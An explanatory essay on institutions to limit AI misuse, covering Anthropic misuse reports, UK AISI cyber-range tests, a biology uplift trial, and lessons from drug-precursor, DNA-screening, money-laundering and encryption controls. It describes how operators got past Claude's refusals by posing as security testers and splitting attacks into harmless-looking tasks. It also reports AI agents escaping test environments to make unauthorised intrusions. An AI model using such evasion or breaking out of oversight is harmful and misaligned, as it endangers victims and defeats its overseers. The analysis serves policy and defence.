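# New institutions and social processes to limit the misuse of advanced AI

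## What is misuse of advanced AI, and at what points can society prevent it?

Misuse of advanced AI is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or an organisation, to cause unlawful or serious harm. Its main forms are fraud, hacking, weapons development, political repression and the seizure of power. Some proposed institutions would control who may use the strongest systems. Others would require companies to report incidents, admit auditors or pay for damage. Others would prepare power grids and hospitals for attacks that are not prevented, and a smaller group would restrain the governments and executives who would run the others.

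Misuse is hard to prevent mostly because AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both valuable legitimate uses and seriously harmful ones, and the same ability often serves both. A model that can find a hole in a company's network can help either the company's security staff or a thief. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gives an example from biology. Several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, but in tiny doses it treats migraines.

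"Advanced" refers here to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to whatever follows them. Many proposals look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), sets a higher bar of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The exact threshold matters less for misuse, because a model can be very good at breaking into computers without meeting any of these definitions.

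### Misuse, accidents and agents without authorisation

Misuse differs from an accident in that the harm is intended. In an accident, someone uses an AI system for an ordinary purpose and causes harm that nobody wanted, as when a court relies on a biased tool to predict reoffending.

In 2026 much of the public argument turned to a different sort of event, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although no human had asked them to. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an opinion essay on civil defence in Small Wars Journal, says that Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three unauthorised intrusions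 by its models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had a case. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

These incidents drove much of the recent lawmaking on AI, but they involved no malicious user. The people in charge were running tests. After describing the break-outs, the Small Wars Journal essay calls for background checks and psychological screening of anyone who works with the most dangerous tools. Screening might keep such tools from a criminal, but it would have done little to prevent the July incidents. The essay also proposes requiring two trusted people to approve any sensitive agent task, which fits those incidents better.

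Intention is also hard to observe. To an AI company, a request to scan a network or plan a virology experiment looks much the same whoever sends it. Sometimes even the person making the request does not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

### Who misuses AI, and what do they lack?

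The useful measure of AI's contribution is uplift, meaning how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. Uplift depends on what the person lacked to begin with.

A person acting alone usually lacks skill and manpower. Anthropic's 2026 report includes a hacktivist who used stolen access keys to run a campaign against several victims. The company judged that a year earlier this work would have required many skilled operators. If that judgement is right, many more people could now attempt such a campaign, and most of them are unknown to the police.

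Criminal and terrorist groups have motive and some organisation but few specialists. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and extorts the data's owners. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A cell in northern Yemen lacked software engineers, so it used Claude to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. It assigned coding, research and review to three separate instances of the model. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

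States already employ the specialists, so AI mostly gives them speed and spares them work that defenders used to force on them. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malicious software, its makers have to build a new one. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents watch for detection and then rebuild the software until security products no longer flagged it.

People who already hold power, such as a president, a police chief or the head of an AI company, are an unusual case. They have money, staff and lawful access, but their subordinates may not obey them. Repression and coups have needed large numbers of soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. AI that reads intercepted messages or steers drones makes some of those people unnecessary. Bernardi and colleagues mention that AI could one day replace policy-makers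 and military commanders. They describe this as a gradual change that may happen without anyone intending harm, but a ruler could also choose it. There is little public evidence of this kind of misuse so far, though the operations that Anthropic disrupted included surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

### From a trained model to a lost weapon design

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps. They illustrate the steps with a cybercriminal who automates spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular recipients.

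1. **Development.** A company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages.
2. **Diffusion.** The model becomes available to users, the criminal among them.
3. **Use.** The criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
4. **Initial harm.** An employee falls for one, and the criminal gains access to sensitive documents. For the criminal this is the first success of the plan.
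5. **Impact.** The criminal sells the documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Society can intervene just before each step. In the table below, the first two rows apply Bernardi and colleagues' general measures to the phishing case, and the last three follow their discussion of that case.

| Point of intervention | What it changes | In the phishing case |
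|---|---|---|
| Development | Which capabilities exist | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, or to mark its text as machine-written |
| Diffusion | Who can obtain them | The developer releases the model in stages, offers it only through an online service that it monitors, and closes abusers' accounts |
| Avoidance | Whether anyone attempts the harmful use | The manufacturer makes staff names and contact details hard to find; the state credibly threatens punishment |
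| Defence | Whether the attempt succeeds | Staff receive training, software flags suspect emails, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | How much damage follows | The company keeps false documents among the real ones; the government gives staff with know-how reasons not to work for the foreign state |

The first two rows list capability-modifying measures, which affect what AI capabilities exist or who can obtain them. The other three list adaptation measures, which leave the capabilities and their spread as they are and change something else in society to reduce the harm. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

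Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as a form of avoidance, even though a prison sentence comes after the harm, because it mainly serves to deter future offenders. The other way to achieve avoidance is to withhold something the misuser needs. In the phishing case, that is a list of names. For a weapon, it may be a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, service or supplier that an authority can supervise.

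Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why society should not rely on the first two steps alone to prevent misuse. The hardest to overcome is the falling cost of training. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. A rule tied to a fixed level of capability therefore applies to ever smaller developers and, in principle, eventually to private citizens. The second reason is that models and their capabilities leak. Users talk models out of their restrictions, thieves can steal a model, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download and run beyond the developer's supervision. (On AISI's cyber tasks,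 open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in 2025 and, AISI later found, by less in 2026.) The third reason is dual use, since making a model unlearn virology also makes it useless to students of virology.

Bernardi and colleagues support capability-modifying measures as well as adaptation. Adaptation is slow. Societies took decades to act on what they knew about smoking, and adapting after an irreversible harm is too late. Staged release helps with adaptation by delaying diffusion, which gives everyone downstream some time to prepare. Adaptation also requires many more organisations to act. A handful of companies can change how frontier models reach the public, whereas phishing defences need action from every arms manufacturer, hospital and town hall, and many will not act. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt by spotting risks,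 choosing responses and checking whether those responses work.

Their scheme sorts measures into categories but doesn't rank them, and they explicitly make no claim about the merits of their examples. Which steps are worth the effort depends on what misusers can already do.

### How strong is the evidence of misuse?

The evidence of misuse is strongest for hacking. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic considers the group, which it labels GTG-1002, to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the next stage at fixed points. The agent mapped networks, found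 weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one sequence the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this sort of request. The operators got round the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and by using software to split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on their own. In terms of the causal chain, the development measure failed, and a diffusion measure ended the campaign late, after the attack had run long enough to trigger detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found and warned affected organisations.

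The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work Claude did. It doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the same group would have managed without Claude, and nobody outside the group knows that. The toolkit was mostly ordinary open-source software, and a state-backed team might have got into a handful of organisations anyway, given more people or more months. Claude also slowed the operators at times, because its output included passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

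Ten months later Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. It chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The closest thing to a count is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which includes only people caught misusing one company's models.

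Victims have since begun to report attacks themselves. In late 2026 the Canadian government, the British welfare and pensions department and the European Commission each disclosed attacks that officials linked to AI tools. Canada did not name an attacker or say whether information had been stolen, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), and its officials said that many of the techniques were well known and that AI mainly shortened the time available to respond. In the Commission's case, investigators reportedly found ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own; Microsoft has also seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Developers cannot recall a free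 framework, but if the model it uses runs on a company's servers, that company can still close the account. If the model is open-weight, society can only adapt to the misuse.

#### Tests in simulated networks

Incidents show what attackers did but are weak evidence of what the newest models could do. To test that, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. Its first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI reported that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. These were easy targets with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said at the time that it could not tell how the model would fare against a well-defended system, according to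 Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

So AISI built a harder one, "Zero Energy", which has strong access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Its designers did not deliberately include a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, which one person could easily afford.

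Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human or AI security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description can be consistent with the caveats, because better software around the model or a larger budget would probably raise its performance, while a competent security team would lower its chance of success. AISI did not measure the effect of a security team, or how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is evidence of capability and only indirectly of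 uplift. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

#### Biology

In a randomized experiment on laboratory skills relevant to biological weapons, access to the leading AI models of 2025 did not raise novices' success rate, though this may not hold for later models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience over 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the AI models with safety filters off.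 Participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial detected no benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The more detailed measures favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group had got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled estimate, which Hong and colleagues made after seeing the results, gives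 the AI group about 1.4 times the chance of success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best summary is probably a modest benefit, perhaps none. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The result applies only narrowly. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the lab, or join the steps into a complete project, so their task was easier than the real one. But the result may also understate how much AI can help, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants were novices, who are the least able to notice when a model is wrong.

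Trained people may gain more. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This is a developer's assessment of its own models, and Anthropic is expressing uncertainty, not claiming that the help is large. The report also describes cases from actual use. In one, a customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The people in these cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, so nobody has shown that the cases are misuse. They do show experts going to some trouble to get the help. The most important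 question for policy here is how much AI helps a trained biologist with a working laboratory, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

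## Which checks have stopped private misuse of other dual-use technologies?

Governments have tried for decades to keep other dual-use technologies away from criminals and terrorists, and some of those attempts produced data of a kind that AI policy still lacks. The closest comparisons for private misuse are domestic checks, such as laws that require chemical wholesalers to register their customers or banks to report unusual transfers. Treaties bind states, so they restrict private misusers only through the laws that each state then passes.

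### Why some technologies are easier to govern

Elisa Harris's *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of three technologies, followed by biology and then information technology.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. When Harris wrote in the mid-2010s, 15 countries had plants that could produce them, fewer than ten supplied the technology, and governments were the main actors. In biology, one group of states had export controls on more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, and thousands of private and university laboratories had good reasons to own them. A cyber weapon requires no special material, so anyone with a computer can in principle write one, though the most sophisticated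 attacks still take skill.

Harris lists 27 kinds of governance measure and marks which of them exist for each technology. Biology has examples of 25 and nuclear technology of 22, one of them only partial. Information technology has five: laws against computer crime, an international commitment to pass such laws, export controls, an agreement to harmonise those controls, and a professional code of ethics. None of the five limits who inside a country may have the technology. (The count flatters biology, which lacks the most important nuclear measure, international inspection.)

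Harris gives a technical and a political reason for this pattern. Cyber weapons have no chokepoints, which she thinks makes governing their development nearly impossible. She also argues that governments accept limits on themselves only when the stakes are high enough. The stakes that had previously counted were human lives, and no cyberattack had visibly killed anyone.

We can't tell from her three cases which reason matters more, because nuclear technology has both chokepoints and terrifying effects, while cyber weapons had neither. Advanced AI may well combine the two differently, with high stakes and a supply that is concentrated for frontier systems but dispersed for less advanced ones. So it helps to look within single countries, where a check took effect on a known date and somebody measured what happened next.

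Punishing misuse afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it. Harris, Acton and Lin point out in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that victims often cannot identify who carried out a biological attack or cyberattack, which weakens any threat of retaliation.

### Drug precursors

The best evidence on chokepoints comes from methamphetamine. Most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold remedies. An illegal producer can find substitutes for most of the other ingredients, but these two come from an industrial process too complex to run in a kitchen. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reported that just nine factories in the world made them.

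US law regulated the sellers of drug precursors. From 1989 wholesalers had to record their sales, open the records to inspection and report suspicious transactions. A 1993 law extended these duties to distributors of single-ingredient ephedrine tablets and allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

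Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened after the authorities closed two businesses. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 percent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. These effects are very large for a drug policy.

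But the effects faded. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests had nearly done so within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even at the height of the shortage.

The study is persuasive because the shock was sudden, its cause was known, and many separate indicators moved together. But there was only one such shock, and Dobkin and Nicosia relied mainly on comparing outcomes before and after it. Anything else that changed in the drug market over those eighteen months could therefore have shortened or lengthened the apparent effect.

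#### How producers got round the rules

American lawmakers spent the next decade closing gaps in their own definitions. The 1989 controls covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, so producers bought tablets. When the 1993 law covered tablets of pure ephedrine, producers switched to products that combined it with other drugs. A 1996 law covered those products but exempted blister packs. A 2000 law lowered the limit on a single purchase from 24 grams to 9 but kept the exemption. By 2004, many domestic laboratories were using cold medicine from local pharmacies as their raw material.

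Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by restricting those medicines. Typically, customers could buy only a limited amount and had to show identification, and pharmacists kept the packets behind the counter and logged each sale. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it removes the effect of changes that affected the whole country.

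The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by an estimated 36 percent and domestic production capacity by about a quarter. The estimated changes in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 per gram to a rise of $2.89, against an average price of $49, and none was statistically significant. Drug arrests and positive drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals did not fall. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, mostly Mexico, which the DEA estimated was already supplying about half of the market.

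The 36 percent fall counts only laboratories that police discovered, since nobody has a census of illegal laboratories. If the logbooks helped officers find more of them, as some police departments reported, the true fall was larger. The workplace test data end in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. Neither problem seems big enough to overturn the main result. Fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and less toxic waste, which Dobkin and colleagues count as a success in its own right, even though the policy did not succeed in reducing drug use.

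Stricter pharmacy rules did no better. After Mississippi made the medicines prescription-only in 2010, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with an estimate of what would have happened there without the law. They found that the law reduced the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

#### Evidence across drugs and countries

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, most of them American. They judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective. They judged both closures of rogue companies effective, as well as five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales. Even seven is a generous count, because it includes the Mississippi law and the state laws of 2004 and 2005,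 which they counted as effective only because the number of laboratories fell.

The table separates what happened to supply from what happened to users in five of the larger cases.

| Intervention | Supply | Use and harm | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US closure of two ephedrine suppliers, 1995 | Price tripled; purity fell from 90% to 20% | Hospital admissions down 50%; no clear fall in property or violent crime | 4 months for price, about 18 for the rest |
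| US state limits on cold medicine, 2004–06 | Laboratories down 36%; no rise in price | No change found in drug tests | Not applicable to use |
| Mexican closure of a pseudoephedrine importer, 2007 | The more potent form of the drug down 27% in US seizures | Treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico; past-year use down 35% in the US | Partial recovery from 2008 on one measure; lower US use until at least 2013 |
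| US control of a chemical for making heroin, 1989 | Price up 93%; purity down 40% | The heroin study measured supply only | 2–5 years |
| US control of sodium permanganate, used for cocaine, 2006 | Price doubled; purity down 35% | Past-year use down 32% | Little recovery in 5–8 years |

The last two rows are surprising because the effects reported for cocaine and heroin lasted longer than those in 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia had attributed the 1995 success to a highly concentrated supply of inputs, and Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes their warning that it might be difficult to repeat for cocaine and heroin. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can change their recipe or move their laboratory, whereas cocaine and heroin producers have fewer chemical substitutes and depend on where the crops grow.

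That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for these two drugs is shakier. Most of it comes from a single team, led by James Cunningham. One exception is a 2017 study by Delcher and colleagues, which found fewer maternal and neonatal hospital stays after the sodium permanganate rule. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve of the Cunningham team's studies and found a problem with the timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, but in the studies retail prices and purity change as soon as each regulation takes effect. Colombia also got a new defence minister in July 2006, who moved resources from destroying crops to attacking laboratories and shipments, and cocaine seizures rose by 60 percent over the next three years. Either this shift or the precursor regulation could explain the fall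 in American cocaine use from 2007. Giommoni doesn't conclude that the results are wrong, and he considers the American methamphetamine findings of the 1990s well supported, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia reached similar results independently.

Elsewhere the controls mostly failed. The Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, but arrests and hospital admissions for non-fatal poisoning did not fall, apparently because organised groups bought the medicines in neighbouring countries that had not done the same. Canada licensed its dealers in 2003, and hospital admissions rose. The Australian state of Queensland connected its pharmacies to a shared electronic record of sales, about as thorough a customer check as any retailer has operated. After 90 percent of pharmacies had joined, the number of laboratories discovered rose, as did treatment admissions for a time. The researchers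 could not determine whether more laboratories were discovered because the record helped the police or because there were more to find.

In a 2023 study summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimate that precursor controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. This should have raised street prices sharply, but imports from Mexico offset 62 to 83 percent of the effect.

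Harm can also fall even if the number of users doesn't. After Mexico limited pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, treatment admissions there dropped by 12 percent, while the number of American users did not measurably change. Producers had switched to a recipe that yields a weaker form of methamphetamine. Similarly, a check on AI could leave misusers with worse tools, a benefit that counting misusers would miss.

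This literature has another large gap. Giommoni notes that the effects on the legal economy remain unexplored, although almost every one of these chemicals has lawful uses. The studies can therefore show whether a control disrupted a drug market, but not whether that justified the inconvenience to lawful users, such as people buying cold medicine.

#### Lists that go out of date

Europe now struggles with designer precursors, chemicals that traffickers' suppliers create to fall outside the official list. These chemicals usually have no lawful use, so banning them costs the legal economy almost nothing, but each ban comes after the chemical is in circulation. EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, announced controls on nine more substances from 18 September 2026, eight of them linked to one family of synthetic stimulants. The European Commission has also proposed replacing its two existing regulations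 with one that covers trade both within the EU and across its borders, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026).

A rule that names forbidden items will always lag behind new ones. Regulators can update the list faster, or they can define what they control by its function, which is harder to write into law and harder for an honest seller to apply.

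### Explosives precursors

EU rules restrict the sale of chemicals that can be used to make bombs at home. According to EU Reporter's *#SecurityUnion*, members of the public are banned from buying certain chemicals and need a licence for some others, but farmers and pool-cleaning firms can still buy what they need. The rules apply both online and in shops, and companies and national authorities share information.

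Whether this prevents bombings is much harder to establish than whether ephedrine controls prevented hospital admissions. Drug markets produce thousands of prices, arrests and admissions every month, so a sudden change is visible. Bomb attacks are rare, so a period without one is only weak evidence that a law works. If a country suffers an attack once every five years on average, the chance of ten years without one is about 14 percent even if a new law has no effect, and about 37 percent if the law halves the risk. Ten years without an attack is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely under the effective law as under the ineffective one.

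Checks against engineered pandemics are even harder to judge by outcomes, because the expected interval between events is far longer and one failure could outweigh every success. Evaluators usually test the steps that come before the harm instead. For example, an authority can send undercover buyers to see whether shops sell them restricted chemicals, and count refusals, thefts and reports. These tests show whether a check is operating, but not how many attacks it prevents, because that depends on how many people try and what else they could use.

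### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Customers can now upload a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The DNA is a precursor, and the dangerous part of an order is the information in it. Customers rely on a few dozen specialised suppliers to turn that information into physical DNA.

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and passes close matches to a human reviewer. The supplier also checks whether the customer and their institution exist and have a plausible reason to want the item. The sequence alone is often not enough to decide whether to fill an order, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

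When Harris compiled her list, two industry associations had promised to screen orders and the US government had published guidelines for doing it, but none of this was compulsory. Screening costs money and delays delivery, which puts suppliers that do it at a disadvantage, and someone intent on misuse needs to find only one supplier that doesn't.

Tests of the system have been discouraging. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported an FBI-approved exercise in which they placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Joining the fragments into a working virus takes the sort of skill that almost nobody showed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The buyers were also real biosecurity researchers, so the exercise tested the sequence check more severely than the customer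 check. Still, because only two of the 38 orders were stopped, a buyer refused by one supplier could probably have got the fragments from another.

AI makes the matching harder. Protein-design models can propose a protein with a quite different sequence that may still do what the original does, much as a chemist can design a substitute for a controlled precursor. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, used such models to generate tens of thousands of variants of dozens of toxins and other proteins of concern. Many got past the screening software that suppliers use. The team told the software makers before publishing, and once the makers had written a patch, the tools caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

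Nobody made these proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer prediction, and the true share of dangerous variants that would still get past the check is unknown. Missing 3 percent is also more worrying than it sounds if a patient attacker can generate more candidates. Still, the defenders were able to repair the check within months, at a small number of firms, before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw. By comparison, American lawmakers took at least 15 years to extend controls from ephedrine powder to blister packs.

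Governments have been slow to require screening. By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain required every DNA supplier to screen orders. A 2024 US framework required buyers using federal research money to choose suppliers that screen, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply. An executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised but did not extend it to private buyers. Britain had voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law with compulsory checks, which would still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Even a binding rule would not solve the problem of benchtop machines, which let laboratories print short pieces of DNA themselves.

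### Rules against money laundering

Banks check customers on a far larger scale than chemical or DNA suppliers do, so they are the obvious test of whether such checks work when almost everyone is a customer. A bank must identify its customers, examine the risky ones more closely, watch for unusual transactions, and report any it finds to a government unit in a suspicious-activity report. American firms file more than four million of these reports a year.

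Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, compared the money authorities recover with estimates of what criminals earn. He concluded that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

Both figures in that comparison are rough, because nobody knows what criminals earn and many countries keep poor records of what they confiscate. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be below 1 percent.

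The better objection is that Pol counted only confiscated funds, and recovering money is only one purpose of the rules. A customer check may also deter some criminals from using banks, push others into slower and more expensive channels, and leave records that later help detectives solve a kidnapping or a fraud. But supporters of the rules have not measured those benefits well. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, found that official evaluations of national systems made little serious use of data. Pol's figure is probably a fair estimate of how little money the authorities take back, but it is a poor guide to how much crime the rules prevent, for which no good estimate seems to exist.

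The weakness comes partly from incentives. A regulator can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transfer but will rarely punish it for reporting a harmless one, so banks file many reports, and the ones that matter are hard to find. Illicit money also looks the same as any other money. A chemical wholesaler has reason to be suspicious when an unknown firm orders a tonne of ephedrine, but a bank learns very little from seeing $9,000 move between two companies. An AI company that receives a request to scan a network is in a position closer to the bank's, because the request reveals little about whether the user intends harm.

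### Encryption in the 1990s

The American attempt to stop strong encryption spreading abroad is the closest case to a control on AI models themselves, because the controlled item was software. During the Cold War, the US government classed encryption as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. This worked tolerably well while the government and a few contractors held most of the expertise and encryption products were usually machines.

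The expertise then became public. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key, and a practical algorithm, RSA, followed within two years. Banks needed encryption for transfers, and later online shops needed it for card payments, so many lawful users soon wanted what the controls withheld. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP on the internet. After that, a foreign government or a drug trafficker could download strong encryption in minutes. Activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts, partly to show that the law allowed a book to leave the country but treated the same text on a disk as a weapon.

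American companies, meanwhile, complied by selling weakened versions of their products abroad. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. The controls therefore mostly harmed ordinary foreign customers of law-abiding firms and barely affected anyone with a strong reason to hide. The harm also continued after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

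The government also tried to preserve its own access to encrypted communications. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given phones and computers strong encryption with a back door that the authorities could open with a court order. Civil-liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected that this would make mass surveillance easier, and the administration had dropped the plan by 1996.

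The courts removed some of the remaining legal support for export controls on encryption. The State Department had told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he would need an arms dealer's licence to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal district court ruled in his case that source code is a form of speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court took the same view in 2000 in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who could not teach his course to foreign students without risking an export offence. By then the administration had lifted most of the restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software. The Supreme Court has never decided the question of whether source code is speech.

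The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. This suited the intelligence agencies, since most people use whatever protection comes with a product. But by about 1991, nine years before the government gave them up, the controls had failed as a check on determined misusers.

### Where the checks worked

The most dramatic success, in 1995, depended on a concentrated supply. Two companies provided more than half of an input that drug producers could not make themselves, and the DEA could close them without first proving that they meant to break the law. The pharmacy laws regulated the same substance at tens of thousands of counters and did not reduce drug use. Controls are most effective where there are the fewest suppliers, which is usually some distance upstream from the misuser.

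Concentration alone was not enough to make controls last. Recovery took eighteen months in 1995 because producers found other forms of the same ingredient, and the Czech controls failed because a neighboring country was still selling. If the findings on heroin and cocaine are right, controls last longer where the chemistry offers few substitutes. Where substitutes exist, controls have to change as quickly as the substitutes do. The DNA-screening patch is an encouraging example, but it repaired only the software of firms that had chosen to screen.

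Customer checks work only if suspicious requests look different from ordinary ones. An order for a genetic sequence from a dangerous virus, or for an unusually large amount of ephedrine, gives a supplier reason to ask questions, but a bank transfer seldom does. The checks also require that the supplier can still withhold the product. Once the encryption program PGP was on the internet, no supplier could stop people from getting it.

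Frontier AI models that companies run on their own servers resemble ephedrine in 1995. There are few suppliers, most misusers cannot build a substitute, and the supplier can close an account. Open-weight models resemble PGP. The gap between closed and open models on AISI's cyber tasks suggests that a capability can spread from closed to open models within months, so a check on access to it will probably work only for a limited time. The 1995 check was also temporary, but it was worthwhile because many fewer people ended up in hospital over the next year or so. For AI, the value of that time depends largely on whether hospitals, software makers and laboratories use it to prepare.

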